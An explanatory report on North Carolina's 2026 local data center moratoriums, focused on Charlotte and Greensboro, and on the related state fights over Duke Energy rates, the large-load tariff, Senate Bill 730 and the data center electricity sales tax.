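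The council could have stopped American Tower without a moratorium by voting against the rezoning. Postponing the decision spared council members a vote on the most unpopular project in the city, but it left the neighbors without an answer until as late as October 2027. The moratorium made more difference on land where the rules allow data centers by right. Mazuera Arias said developers could build them in seven zoning districts, often without public scrutiny, according to Ramsey's *Charlotte halts new data center construction, joining growing group in NC*.

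### The task force and the draft rules

The city split the 150 days in half, with research until August 22 and proposals for new rules after that. Its Office of Sustainability led a staff team that included planners, lawyers, Charlotte Water and county health officials. On July 9, a focus group of residents, developers, environmentalists and utility experts met to review what the city knew. The group's listed members included Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition.

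In August the council appointed a task force to recommend policy. The City of Charlotte's *Data Centers* (2026) lists 19 members, 11 of them chosen by council members. The others came from city advisory committees, business districts, the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and CleanAIRE NC, one of the groups that sued Stokes County. Dawkins and Welton both had seats. None of the listed affiliations is a data center company or a labor union.

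Staff proposed seven meetings between August 14 and September 24, the last only if needed. The task force was to cover nine policy areas with help from outside experts. The seven meetings would have totaled 16.5 hours, or less than two hours per area.

The city consulted the public at the same time. The City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026) announced a survey in which residents could rank their concerns, and six public meetings in September, two of them online. Residents could also comment on an online map. The city planned to post the task force's recommendation and a draft policy on its website afterward, and the council would hold a hearing before voting.

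That schedule left only five weeks after the survey closed on September 30 to write the rules, advertise and hold a hearing, and vote before the moratorium expired. A delay at any stage would have made an extension necessary.

On August 3, staff gave the council's transportation, planning and development committee a list of possible rules, sorted by whether the city had the power to adopt them. The main entries in City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026) were:

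| Subject | City could do | City could not do | Under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Require a conservation plan with each application | Require a particular cooling system | Regular reports on water use |
| Zoning | Require more notice or an information meeting | Remove districts where data centers are now allowed | A new definition, with added requirements for high-intensity sites |
| Energy | Require a conservation plan | Require a particular cooling system | Measures in a pending state bill |
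| Noise | Require a mitigation plan and update the noise ordinance | Ban all noise | Limits on low-frequency humming |
| Light | Require a lighting study | Ban all outdoor lighting | Stricter limits on glare and color |
| Air and site closure | Require an air quality study and a plan for dismantling the site | Change air standards without state or federal approval | Fossil-fuel generators only for emergencies and testing |

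Most of the measures in the second column would require developers to submit plans or studies rather than meet a numerical limit. A noise plan protects neighbors only if the city can reject a bad one, and staff warned that the city would probably need outside reviewers to judge the plans. Most of the stricter ideas were still under evaluation. Speakers in May had asked for mandatory closed-loop cooling, but staff concluded that the state building code prevents the city from requiring it. The list did not include a limit on daily water use.

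The restriction on fossil-fuel generators would stop a developer from running a data center on gas turbines while waiting for a grid connection, as Project Delta's developer plans to do in Stokes County.

The next day WSOC-TV ran the headline *Charlotte updates data center regulations during ongoing moratorium* (2026), but the city had not changed any regulations. The article described a task force that had yet to meet and officials discussing what they could legally require. As of October 28, the city still planned to hire a consultant for "detailed mitigation requirements and policy language," according to the City of Charlotte. The city's timeline of the moratorium includes no hearing or vote on new rules. By late October, Charlotte had prepared a list of options but had not adopted any of them.

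### The extension and the legal test

On September 8, before five of the six public meetings took place, staff asked for more time. The committee supported an extension of up to nine months. Craig said staff needed to work on air pollution monitoring and noise levels, WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026) reported. Other reasons were public comment, coordination with the state's Department of Environmental Quality and study of other cities' policies. The task force also wanted all the rules to take effect together, arguing that piecemeal changes could lead to further moratoriums and more uncertainty for business, according to WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals*.

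By late September the city also wanted the extension so it could study data center research by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research nonprofit (WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026)). The proposed extension had grown to as much as 11 months by the hearing on October 12. The council approved it unanimously on October 26, so the moratorium can now last more than three times as long as the council first planned.

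On the night of the vote, council members mainly talked about the state legislature. They were waiting to see whether it would change local authority over data centers, regulate the industry itself or pass a two-year statewide moratorium, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). Mazuera Arias hoped the state would restore some of the city's planning powers. Owens said the council had no other option, according to Turner's *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026).

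Owens was right about the practical choice. Without an extension, the old rules would have applied again after November 5, and a developer could have locked them in by submitting a complete application. But the statute allows an extension only if the city has taken the feasible steps it first proposed and new facts warrant more time.

Waiting for the legislature is a weak argument under the second condition, because continued uncertainty about bills the committee already knew about is not obviously a new fact. On June 1, a week before the original vote, staff had told the committee about at least nine data center bills, including Senate Bill 730. The down-zoning law was then almost 18 months old. A bill introduced after June 8, or a major change to an older one, would be better evidence.

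The World Resources Institute report gives the city a stronger case. It assesses some environmental effects specific to Charlotte, which the council could not have considered in June. If the extension ordinance connects those findings to particular rules, such as air monitoring or limits on low-frequency noise, a judge could reasonably accept the findings as new facts that require more work.

As promised, the city set up the staff team, commissioned research and consulted residents extensively. But in June it had also promised recommendations from an environmental consultant, and the institute's report does not directly recommend any changes to Charlotte's rules. The task force had not finished its recommendations either. A developer could point out that in August city staff identified several rules that did not require action by the legislature, and that the council adopted none of them.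 The city could answer that it would be unreasonable to require a noise plan before deciding how much noise to allow. That is a fair reason to delay the noise plan, but a less convincing one for delaying a requirement to hold an extra neighborhood meeting.

Driggs said the council had the freedom "to do what we think is necessary" during the moratorium, but the statute allows less than that. If the legislature does nothing by October 2027, another extension on the same grounds would be much harder to defend.

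American Tower has the clearest reason to sue, because it is the only developer on the June list whose project the pause stopped. But winning would do little for the company, since the council could then hold the hearing and reject the rezoning.

### The unions' objection

Opposition to the moratorium had broadened by October. At the October 12 hearing, residents asked the council to extend the moratorium, and workers asked for it to be lifted (Turner 2026, *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents*). Some council members said on October 26 that labor unions, which WSOC-TV did not name, had told them the moratorium was keeping union members from getting new work.

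The unions' objection is stronger for the long term than for the near term. The moratorium does not stop work on the exempt projects, which include two of the largest data centers ever planned in the state, and a developer who applied in the summer of 2026 would have needed months of design and review before hiring many workers. But construction crews need new projects when the current ones end, and a developer who can't apply in Charlotte until late 2027 may build in another city or state instead.

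Council members acknowledged the concern. Anderson called data centers "an economic opportunity that we're seeing expand throughout the country," and others hoped clearer rules would eventually bring jobs to the city. They also wanted to protect water and air, and Mayfield asked how far future data centers would have to be from homes. None voted for a shorter pause or against the extension.

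## Summer 2026: Greensboro, Randolph County and a count above thirty

Greensboro, the state's third-largest city, adopted a moratorium on August 18 that applies only to data centers with a power demand above 10 MW, while Charlotte's covers new data centers of nearly any size. In Randolph County, just south of Greensboro, residents also asked for a pause, but on August 3 the commissioners adopted permanent restrictions instead. Randolph should therefore not be counted among the local moratoriums, whose number rose above 30 in August.

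### Greensboro

At a council meeting on May 4, a resident urged Greensboro to adopt a moratorium. Several council members then voiced concern about the surge of proposals elsewhere in the state, according to WFDD's *Greensboro City Council members concerned about data center influx in NC* (2026). One of them, Crystal Black, worried about data centers coming to her own district. Three months later, the council voted unanimously to hold a hearing on a 120-day pause. WFAE's *Greensboro, Randolph officials take steps to address data centers* (2026) reported that Black called the proposal a "balanced solution" that would keep the city's economic momentum going.

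The 10 MW threshold provides most of the balance. A project like American Tower's 3 MW data center, which set off the dispute in Charlotte, could go ahead in Greensboro, but not one like Flexential's 36 MW project in Salisbury. A developer might try to avoid the threshold by proposing 9 MW now and more later. Montgomery County, Maryland, guards against this by adding up the demand of grouped facilities, according to S&P Global.

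Greensboro's hearing began on August 17 and ran into a second day, and many speakers asked for a 32-month pause, according to Govly's *Special City Council Meeting 08-17-26* (2026), an automated summary. That would have lasted until April 2029. A pause that long would be hard to defend, since even Buncombe County needed only 18 months to finish its rules. The council voted 8-0 for a 180-day pause.

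The pause ends on February 14, 2027, and does not affect projects that already have permits or are under construction, according to TradesmenUp, a recruiting company for the building trades. Until then, the city will not accept, process or approve development applications for data centers, data storage and similar uses above the threshold, according to a city notice in the Winston-Salem Journal. The notice also announced council work sessions, the first on September 10 about water and wastewater, and the second two weeks later about state policy, with an official from the Department of Environmental Quality.

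Mayor Pro Tem Denise Turner Roth did not vote because she serves on the board of Gateway Research Park, the planned site of the Dream Center. The project was announced in 2022 as a data center with space for education and training, and the city agreed to give the developer, ImpactData, more than half a million dollars in incentives. City Attorney Lora Cubbage told the council that the site plan had expired in 2025. ImpactData was supposed to start building by the end of 2026, but Cubbage saw "no indication that that's happening at all," according to WHQR's *Greensboro data center moratorium raises questions about Dream Center project* (2026).

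WHQR found it unclear how the moratorium would affect the Dream Center. The effect depends largely on the project's size, since the pause does not apply at 10 MW or below. If the project is larger, ImpactData would struggle to claim an exemption without a valid site plan. Govly's *City Council Meeting 08-18-26* (2026) records that the project's expansion has no vested rights or active permits. But if the pause applies, it would block new applications until six weeks after the developer's deadline to start building, and ImpactData could blame the city for the delay.

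Council members disagree about what should happen in February. Some see no need for more time after months of study, according to Griffin's *Will Greensboro City Council extend data center moratorium?* But on December 2, Moody's *Greensboro considers expanding data center moratorium* (2026) reported a proposal to extend the moratorium by six months and cover all data centers.

For facilities above 10 MW, the proposal is an extension, so it must pass the statute's stricter test. For smaller ones, it is arguably a first moratorium, which needs only the ordinary findings, but the council would still have to explain why it now needs to stop projects it deliberately exempted in August. The notice period before the hearing would give developers of small data centers time to file under the current rules.

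### Randolph County's permanent rules

Randolph County added data centers to its zoning code in April 2024, during a routine update to match state law. Nobody had applied to build one there, but residents packed the Asheboro courthouse for a public hearing on August 3. Randolph Hub's *Randolph County Commissioners Adopt Data Center Restrictions After Packed, Hours-Long Public Hearing* (2026) attributes the turnout to national attention, the lawsuit in neighboring Chatham County, and a Facebook post in which Commissioner Lester Rivenbark urged people to come. More than 30 people spoke. Most opposed any data center under any rules, and at least a dozen wanted a moratorium.

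The commissioners voted unanimously to change the development ordinance. A new data center must now meet these requirements:

- The developer must study the effects on homes, schools, churches and similar places within 1,000 feet of outdoor equipment.
- Noise at the property line may not exceed the level measured before construction or 60 decibels, whichever is greater.
- The cooling system must be a closed loop that an engineer has certified, and the developer must disclose its water source and estimated daily use.
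- The building must connect to the electric grid before it opens. Generators may run only during power failures and for up to four hours of testing a month.
- The owner must post a bond or similar guarantee for the cost of dismantling the site, plus 10 percent.
- Every project needs conditional zoning, whatever the current zoning of the land.

The commissioners added the last and most powerful requirement during the meeting. It gives them a vote on every data center after a public hearing. Under the alternative, a special use permit, any appeal would have bypassed the commissioners and gone to Superior Court.

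Speakers kept asking why the board didn't refuse data centers. County Attorney Ben Morgan answered, "You cannot adopt an ordinance that says 'no data centers.'" He said a court would probably overturn it. That is a good reason not to adopt a ban, but state law expressly permits a temporary pause. A better reason to skip the pause is that conditional zoning lets the board refuse any project and has no end date.

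Requiring a rezoning also carries more legal risk. If the 2024 code let owners in some districts build a data center with a special use permit, they were entitled to the permit once they met the standards. Now they have to persuade elected officials to rezone the land, which a court could easily see as illegal down-zoning. A moratorium would have avoided most of that risk.

The cooling rule may be vulnerable too. Charlotte's staff had concluded that the state building code bars such a requirement. Senate Bill 730 would require closed-loop cooling statewide, but it had not become law. Several speakers in Asheboro doubted that closed loops are really closed. A closed loop does not guarantee low water use, so the commissioners will probably learn more from the disclosure of daily use than from the engineer's certificate.

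Randolph's noise limit is looser than Buncombe County's. At a quiet rural site with a background level of 40 decibels, Buncombe would limit a data center to 40, while Randolph would allow 60, which most people would hear as about four times as loud. Brian Munley, a physician, told the commissioners that low frequencies disrupt sleep and concentration and that sound surveys often leave them out. Randolph requires developers to analyze the existing sound by frequency, but its limit is a single decibel figure, so a low hum could comply and still bother the neighbors.

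The generator rule is stricter than the noise limit and would rule out a plan to run on gas at first, like Project Delta's in Stokes County.

The commissioners promised a separate hearing on data centers once the legislature settles Senate Bill 730, or sooner if a developer applies.

### Pauses in smaller places

Elsewhere, local governments adopted pauses of very different lengths. The end dates below assume no extension.

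| Place | Adopted | Length | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry County, first pause | Early June | 60 days | Early August 2026 |
| Boiling Spring Lakes | June 8 | 1 year | June 2027 |
| Hillsborough | By June 11 | 2 months | By mid-August 2026 |
| Davie County | Early July | 1 year | July 2027 |
| Mount Airy | July 16 | 60 days | Mid-September 2026 |
| Surry County, second pause | July 20 | 2 years | Summer 2028 |
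| Alamance County | August 17 | 1 year | August 2027 |
| Greensboro | August 18 | 180 days | February 14, 2027 |

Surry County, on the Virginia border, enacted a 60-day moratorium that kept developers from filing applications while the county advertised and debated a two-year one. Officials were concerned that the county's ordinances did not address data centers (Diaz, 2026, *Surry County enacts 60-day data center development moratorium*). Staff had already begun drafting amendments when Adrienne Gardner, the development services director, asked for another 24 months because the issue was complex. The county had no data center proposals to consider (WHQR, 2026, *Surry County considers 24-month data center moratorium*). The commissioners unanimously approved the two-year moratorium on July 20 (Diaz, 2026, *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium*).

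Surry County's two-year moratorium will be difficult to justify if anyone challenges it. Chatham County planned no more than a year of work, even though it had a 750 MW project to consider. No developer in Surry has an obvious reason to sue now, but one who arrives in 2027 could reasonably ask why the county still has no rules.

Mount Airy, a city in Surry County, adopted its own pause because a county's development rules generally do not apply inside city limits. The vote was unanimous, and nobody spoke at the hearing (Public Radio East, *Mount Airy joins growing list of communities pausing data center development*, 2026). "It's not anti-business," said Commissioner Chad Hutchens, who thought the pause would help developers too. The day before the vote, Davidson County's commissioners told their staff to draft a six-month moratorium, but in October they rejected it and adopted stricter rules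 (Laissle, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*, 2026).

Residents in orange "Davie Against Data" shirts attended Davie County's hearing, where public comment lasted nearly two hours and speakers raised water use, the environment and public health, WFAE reported. Commissioner Mark Jones opposed a 600-acre campus "whether it's the data center, whether they're making widgets." The moratorium only partly addresses his objection, because developers can still apply to build a factory.

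Hillsborough and Boiling Spring Lakes had no proposals to consider. Hillsborough is near the Research Triangle, and several of its neighbors had already adopted pauses, so developers they turned away might have looked there next. Boiling Spring Lakes is in coastal Brunswick County, where rapid growth was already raising concern about water and sewer capacity. Town manager Gordon Hargrove told Carolina Public Press that the pause gave the town a chance "to say if and how we want them." The down-zoning law may give the town more freedom to decide how data centers are built than whether to allow them.

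Alamance and Yadkin counties both held hearings on August 17. Alamance's commissioners had been considering a six-month pause, according to WFAE, but unanimously adopted a one-year pause after also weighing two years, TradesmenUp reported. Yadkin's commissioners considered a one-year pause, but it is uncertain whether they adopted it. In Guilford County, which surrounds Greensboro, the commissioners put off a six-month moratorium in October after residents argued that it was too short, according to *Guilford County delays data center moratorium* (Laissle, 2026).

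### How many local governments have paused

In late August, Carolina Journal reported that more than 30 local governments had halted new data centers since February. It did not publish a list, and it described the pauses as lasting up to a year, although Surry County had adopted a two-year pause in July. The North State Journal, as relayed by TradesmenUp, counted 28 local governments with moratoriums in early August (11 counties and 17 municipalities) and 34 a month later (14 counties and 20 municipalities).

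Known votes in Greensboro, Whiteville and Hildebran account for the three additional municipalities, and votes in Alamance and Durham counties account for two of the three additional counties. Yadkin County could be the third, but the evidence is only suggestive.

Carolina Journal's figure is probably right, but only by a small margin. Gates County adopted its pause in December 2025, and Clay County adopted its ban in January. If the North State Journal's September total included both, removing them leaves 32 since February.

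The number of counties is hard to settle even from named cases. At least eight had adopted dated pauses on data centers by early August: Gates, Chatham, Rowan, Orange, Swain, Harnett, Surry and Davie. Three others depend on how one counts:

- Clay County has a permanent ban.
- McDowell County unanimously adopted a six-month pause, as The McDowell News reported, but the date of the vote is unclear.
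- Watauga County appeared in a WFAE list of places that had "taken similar steps," but no record of its vote has surfaced. *North Carolina Moratoria* notes that an earlier news report had listed Watauga's pause as passed before the county even held its hearing, apparently confusing it with Boone's.

Including all three brings the total to 11, the same as the North State Journal's count, although the newspaper may have counted different places. WFAE had already reported at least 12 counties in early July.

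Other totals differ mainly because they count different things. The National League of Cities, an association of municipal governments, includes attempted moratoriums as well as adopted ones, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | North Carolina total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *North Carolina Moratoria* | End of April | 19 | 13 measures in force, 1 pending and 5 past |
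| North State Journal | Early August | 28 | Counties and municipalities with moratoriums |
| Carolina Journal | Late August | More than 30 | Pauses since February |
| North State Journal | Early September | 34 | Counties and municipalities with moratoriums |
| Tracker cited by TradesmenUp | Early September | 40, of which 32 active | Also cryptocurrency and battery storage measures |
| National League of Cities | After June | At least 10 | Also proposals and permanent bans |

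The count in the April inventory depends heavily on what qualifies as a moratorium. Only 11 of its 19 entries are dated data center pauses adopted since February. The other eight are five past cryptocurrency measures, Watauga's pending proposal, Clay's ban and a pause Gates County approved in December.

The tracker that TradesmenUp cites lists 16 counties, five cities, 15 towns and one tribal government, for a total of 37, not 32 or 40. The company describes the 37 as the places with active measures, which makes it less likely that 40 is the number of measures they adopted, with some governments acting more than once. The list also includes a measure in Wilson that concerns battery storage, not data centers.

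National trackers miss many local pauses. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research organization, identified 54 local moratoriums nationwide in a July 29 report, according to S&P Global. Yet Georgia Tech researchers found almost 40 in Georgia alone, Route Fifty reported. Adding North Carolina's 28 in early August brings the total for the two states to about 68.

The North State Journal's latest statewide count, from early September, includes 14 of North Carolina's 100 counties and less than 4 percent of its more than 500 municipalities. Those shares are a poor guide to how much land or development the pauses affect, because Charlotte counts the same as the much smaller Boiling Spring Lakes, and a county's pause usually excludes the cities and towns inside it. Hillsborough's two-month pause ended before September unless the town extended it, so more pauses have been adopted since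 February than are still in force.

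## The legislature and the question of who pays for the power

Voters in the NCLCV Foundation's poll chose the cost of electricity more often than any other impact of data centers, but a local pause has almost no effect on that cost. The North Carolina Utilities Commission decides what Duke Energy may charge, and Duke plans power plants and transmission lines for its whole system. Surry County has adopted a two-year pause on data centers, but if a developer builds a campus elsewhere on Duke's system, its customers in Surry could still share any costs the campus does not cover.

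A moratorium could reduce the need for new plants if it stopped a project for good, but the effect would be small. The 750 MW data center planned in Chatham County equals about 5% of Duke's late-stage pipeline of large projects, and few local disputes involve a project that big. If the developer moved to another county that Duke serves, the grid would still have to supply the same demand.

The North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) reviews Duke's plan for meeting demand across the system every two years, and it announced its latest order on November 16. The order approves work toward about 3,800 MW of new gas-fired plants between 2030 and 2033, up to 2,300 MW of solar power and up to 2,700 MW of additional batteries, and it lets some coal plants run longer. Residents commented at five public hearings and in more than 600 written statements, but town councils and county boards had no vote.

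### How an unused power plant can raise other people's bills

A utility recovers the cost of a power plant over decades through its rates. Suppose Duke builds a plant for one data center, and the plant's fixed costs, such as construction and financing, are $100 million a year. The data center reserves the plant's full output but pays only for the share it uses, and one million other customers cover the rest. The table compares that arrangement with a contract requiring the data center to pay for at least 75% of what it reserved.

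| Share of reserved power the data center uses | Cost to other customers, no minimum payment | Cost to other customers, 75% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | $60 million a year ($5.00 a month each) | $25 million a year ($2.08 a month each) |
| None | $100 million a year ($8.33 a month each) | $25 million a year ($2.08 a month each) |

The minimum payment helps only if the company has signed a contract and can pay. If Duke builds a plant because of a forecast and the expected customer never signs, the other customers face the full $100 million. A gas plant can also run for 30 years or more, so if a data center leaves when its contract ends after 15 years, other customers could have to pay for the remaining half of the plant's life.

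Actual losses would probably be smaller than in the example. Duke could use the spare plant to serve other growth, and the commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for imprudent spending.

### Duke's forecast and its case for large customers

Energy use in the Carolinas grew by about 10 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) over the past 15 years. Duke's draft resource plan of October 2025 projects that it will grow by another 80 over the next 15, nearly as much as all of South Carolina used in 2023. Data centers account for more than 85% of the increase, according to UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina’s data center boom is reshaping the state’s energy environment*.

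The forecast is very uncertain. The North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force's *Interim Report* (2026) uses the same plan and gives a range of 16% to 60% for growth in demand on Duke's two North Carolina systems. If Duke built for 60% growth and demand grew by closer to 16%, it would have many plants like the one in the example.

On November 5 Duke put its late-stage pipeline of large-load customers, those big enough to affect a utility's plans, at 15,400 MW. EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026) reported that signed agreements covered 7,800 MW, about half. The pipeline includes factories as well as data centers, and Duke also operates in other states, so the total is not limited to North Carolina data centers. An estimate from the North Carolina Office of the Governor, based on industry data from December 2025, is a better guide to those.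 It put potential data center projects in the state, from early proposals to sites under construction, at 6,300 MW, compared with about 800 MW in operation.

Duke argues that this growth can lower other customers' bills. A utility has large fixed costs, and a new customer that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover them. Harry Sideris, Duke's chief executive, said in Carolina Journal's *Duke Energy signs pledge to shield ratepayers from data center costs*, "Data centers will provide billions of dollars in customer benefits."

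The argument is sound if the data center pays a high enough rate. In a hypothetical 10,000 MW system, existing customers pay $1 billion a year. A data center needs another 1,000 MW, which costs $150 million a year because new plants cost more than old ones. If the data center pays $170 million, everyone else saves $20 million. But if it pays the same average rate per megawatt as other customers, it pays only about $105 million, and the others cover the remaining $45 million.

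In that second case, other customers lose money because the data center's rate is too low. A minimum payment would not have helped, since the data center arrived on time and ran at full load. WHQR reported in February that new power plants could raise bills unless regulators assign their costs to data centers, but that a well-managed boom could lower rates and pay for improvements to the grid.

### The rate increases of 2026

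Duke has two utilities in North Carolina, and both sought rate increases in their latest cases. Duke Energy Carolinas, whose territory includes Charlotte and Greensboro, first sought 18% more from residential customers. It cut the request to about 11.6%, then settled in July for about 9.5% over two years, according to *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally* (McLaughlin, 2026). Duke described the settlement as a 3.7% annual increase because its average includes industrial customers. Duke Energy Progress sought about 15% more from residential customers, and in August Duke announced a settlement that cut that utility's proposed increase by more than half (Duke Energy, 2026).

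The commission approved the increases on November 16. Duke estimates their effect on a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month:

| Utility | Average annual increase, all customers | Added to monthly bill in 2027 | Further addition in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Energy Carolinas | 3.7% | $6.53 | $4.66 |
| Duke Energy Progress | 3.4% | $9.62 | $5.89 |

WSOC TV's *Data centers help ease Duke Energy’s rate increase on residential customers* (2026) noted that the increase was half what Duke first requested. The headline overstates the data centers' role, because Duke Energy Carolinas had agreed to the 3.7% figure in July, almost three months before it reached a deal with data center companies on what they would pay.

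Attorney General Jeff Jackson refused to join the July settlement. He objected mainly to Duke's 9.8% profit rate, which had little to do with data centers. His staff recommended 7.4%, which they estimated would save customers $1.37 billion over two years (McDowell News' *Duke Energy, N.C. officials reach deal on rate hike*). The commission approved 9.8% for both utilities.

### The data center tariff

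On July 23 Duke signed a voluntary federal pledge that households and small businesses would not pay for data centers' power. "A promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," Jackson said. Jackson and Governor Josh Stein, both Democrats, wanted a large-load tariff, a set of rates and terms that the commission could enforce. The July settlement had already committed Duke Energy Carolinas to a fast-track process for writing one.

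In October, Duke, customer advocates and major data center companies agreed on terms that include 10- to 15-year contracts, minimum bills and penalties for leaving early. WSOC TV's *Data center settlement proposes long-term contracts and billing rules* (2026) reported that regulators worried about data centers that might scale back or leave before using the power they had requested. Jackson called the deal a "massive step forward" (Turner, 2026, *NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff 'massive step'*). Clean energy groups wanted stronger protections and a better way to track costs (Winckler, *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable*). NC WARN, the Durham group that wants a statewide freeze, said Duke's claim that the deal would protect customers was false.

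The commission revised the terms in its November orders. As EconoTimes reported, the tariff covers data centers with demand above 50 MW. Those above 100 MW must sign contracts of at least 15 years. The minimum bill is based on 75% of contracted demand, as in the example above, but applies to only part of a customer's charges. Data centers must also help pay for facilities Duke builds specifically for them and back transmission upgrades with letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment.

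The tariff also includes a charge for "stranded" generation, meaning plants left without enough demand to pay for them when a customer leaves at the end of a contract. The commission has not decided how to calculate this charge or how to assign some transmission costs. The Southern Environmental Law Center, representing four advocacy groups, supported parts of the tariff but opposed the orders as a whole, partly because of these gaps.

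The tariff may also not cover some early projects. The October agreement was to apply only to contracts that data centers signed after June 2026. If the commission kept that date, other customers' protection from the cost of older projects depends on terms that Duke negotiated privately.

### Senate Bill 730

The legislature worked on the same problem in Senate Bill 730, the Ratepayer Protection Act. Republican Reps. Dean Arp and Matthew Winslow wrote the House version, which the House passed 69-44 on June 3. WFAE's *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill* (2026) describes its main provisions for data centers of 100 MW or more:

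- Contracts for electricity must last at least 15 years and keep the cost of serving the data center off other customers' bills.
- Local governments may not offer the data center incentives, and must study its sound at buildings within 500 feet.
- The data center may not use evaporative cooling. The state's Department of Environmental Quality must write rules requiring closed-loop or reclaimed-water cooling "as necessary."

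The sound study covers a small area and could leave out homes with a serious noise problem. A machine that produces 70 decibels at 200 feet would produce about 62 at 500 feet, well above Buncombe County's limit of 55. The 100 MW threshold also excludes most of the smaller projects that local governments have dealt with, including Flexential's 36 MW data center in Salisbury. A floor amendment by Arp exempted equipment that only supports a business whose main activity is not handling data (North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment Senate Bill 730* (2026)).

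Winslow argued that data centers, not other customers, should pay for the power and equipment they require. WFAE's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026) reported that the Data Center Coalition objected to the ban on incentives, the contract terms and the cooling mandate. Manufacturers also had concerns about the contract terms. Sponsors softened the cooling mandate the next day but kept the incentive ban and the contract terms.

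Democrats broadly supported the data center rules, but most voted against the bill because it would also bar Duke from retiring coal or gas plants until it had permission to build a large nuclear plant. Rep. Brandon Lofton argued that this would lock customers into expensive coal power, citing Duke's estimate that a reactor would take 10 to 13 years. That somewhat overstates the delay, because the bill requires only permission to build. But Duke expects licensing alone to take about five years and had planned to start retiring coal plants in 2031, so the bill could still delay some closures.

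Arp answered that the state needs to keep reliable power plants running until it can replace them, and recalled the blackouts that Duke imposed on about half a million customers one Christmas Eve. House Republicans defeated a Democratic attempt to split the bill into separate measures on data centers and energy policy. Drew Ball of the environmental group NRDC called the data center rules "a good first step" in the group's *North Carolina Data Center Reforms Tied to More Fossil Fuels*, which criticized the coal provisions.

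The bill returned to the Senate and has been in its Rules Committee since June 8. Senate leader Phil Berger, a Republican, told reporters on the day of the House vote that he was unfamiliar with the details. The Senate's reasons for leaving the bill there are unclear, but its combination of subjects probably hurt its chances. Data center companies, manufacturers and environmental groups each disliked a different part, so few outside groups had a reason to press the Senate to accept the whole bill.

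The commission has since done some of what the bill was meant to do. Its tariff requires 15-year contracts for loads above 100 MW, and its resource plan keeps some coal plants open longer. A statute would be harder to undo, because the commission can revise a tariff in a later case. The bill also includes measures the commission cannot adopt, such as a ban on local incentives.

Kings Mountain's staff worried that Senate Bill 730 might override a local ordinance. Statewide cooling rules could conflict with local ones, but none of the provisions that WFAE and Carolina Journal describe would cancel a local pause. The bill also would not change the 2024 down-zoning law, so a town that wanted to exclude data centers permanently would still have the same legal problem.

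### House Bill 1189

House Bill 1189, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026), would have created a statewide moratorium. Republican Reps. Donnie Loftis and Bill Ward and Democratic Rep. Pricey Harrison sponsored it. From August 1, 2026, to August 1, 2028, the bill would have barred state agencies and local governments from issuing "a permit, certification, or approval for the siting of a datacenter" designed for 100 MW or more.

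During the pause, the North Carolina Collaboratory, a research body at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, would have studied data centers' effects on the grid, electricity rates and water. It would also have measured noise, air quality and property values within three miles of data centers. The bill provided $200,000 for the work and set a deadline of December 1, 2027, which would have left lawmakers eight months to act before the moratorium ended. The bill also required data centers to report their spending, jobs and local incentives each year to keep their tax exemptions.

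The bill would have added to local pauses rather than replaced them. A town could still have stopped smaller projects, and a county whose own pause ended in 2027 would have had to keep refusing permits for hyperscale data centers for another year or so.

The bill could also have stopped projects that local moratoriums can't, because it contained none of the moratorium statute's exemptions. If "siting" included building permits, the bill might have halted the two large campuses in Charlotte, and their developers would almost certainly have sued over their vested rights.

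The bill went to the House Rules Committee on May 5 and advanced no further (UNC School of Government's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026)). Two other House Republicans, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, had argued in April that moratoriums were the wrong answer. House leaders focused on Senate Bill 730, which regulates large data centers without stopping them, and Harrison voted for it.

Democrats separately proposed House Bill 1063, which would require large data centers to generate clean power on site and pay rates based on the cost of serving them (North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer and Resource Protection Act* (2026)). It also went to the House Rules Committee.

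### The sales tax on electricity

The legislature did agree on one measure. The budget, Senate Bill 257, repealed the sales tax exemption for electricity used by qualifying data centers. It kept their exemptions for construction materials, computers, software and cooling equipment. Lawmakers created the data center exemptions in 2010 and expanded them in 2015. House Bill 1213, by the sponsors of House Bill 1189, would have repealed all of them.

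| Exemption | Estimated value | After the 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $20 million a year | Repealed |
| Replacement equipment | $25 million to $37 million a year | Kept |
| Equipment for new data centers | $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion in total, if developers build the full 6,300 MW pipeline | Kept |

Full repeal of the exemptions would raise about $50 million a year now and around $450 million a year if developers built every data center in the pipeline, according to an April memo from the North Carolina Office of the Governor (2026). These are Department of Commerce estimates, which assume that every data center in the state qualifies. By these estimates, the legislature kept the more valuable exemptions.

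House Speaker Destin Hall and Berger, who had not agreed on Senate Bill 730, included repeal of the electricity exemption in their budget framework in May (WFAE's *NC budget framework would roll back data centers' tax exemption* (2026)). The repeal raised money, did not require a deal on coal or nuclear power, and left developers their largest tax breaks. Carolina Public Press reported that Harrison said repeal was "past time" but wanted the equipment exemption to end as well.

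Stein signed the budget on July 7. A second law added a grace period, and tax advisers give different start dates for the tax. EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026) gives the start as billing periods that begin on or after August 6, while Grant Thornton's *North Carolina and Virginia address taxation of data centers* gives August 30. Data centers now pay a combined state and local rate of 7%. A 100 MW data center running at full load all year and paying 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would owe about $4.3 million in tax.

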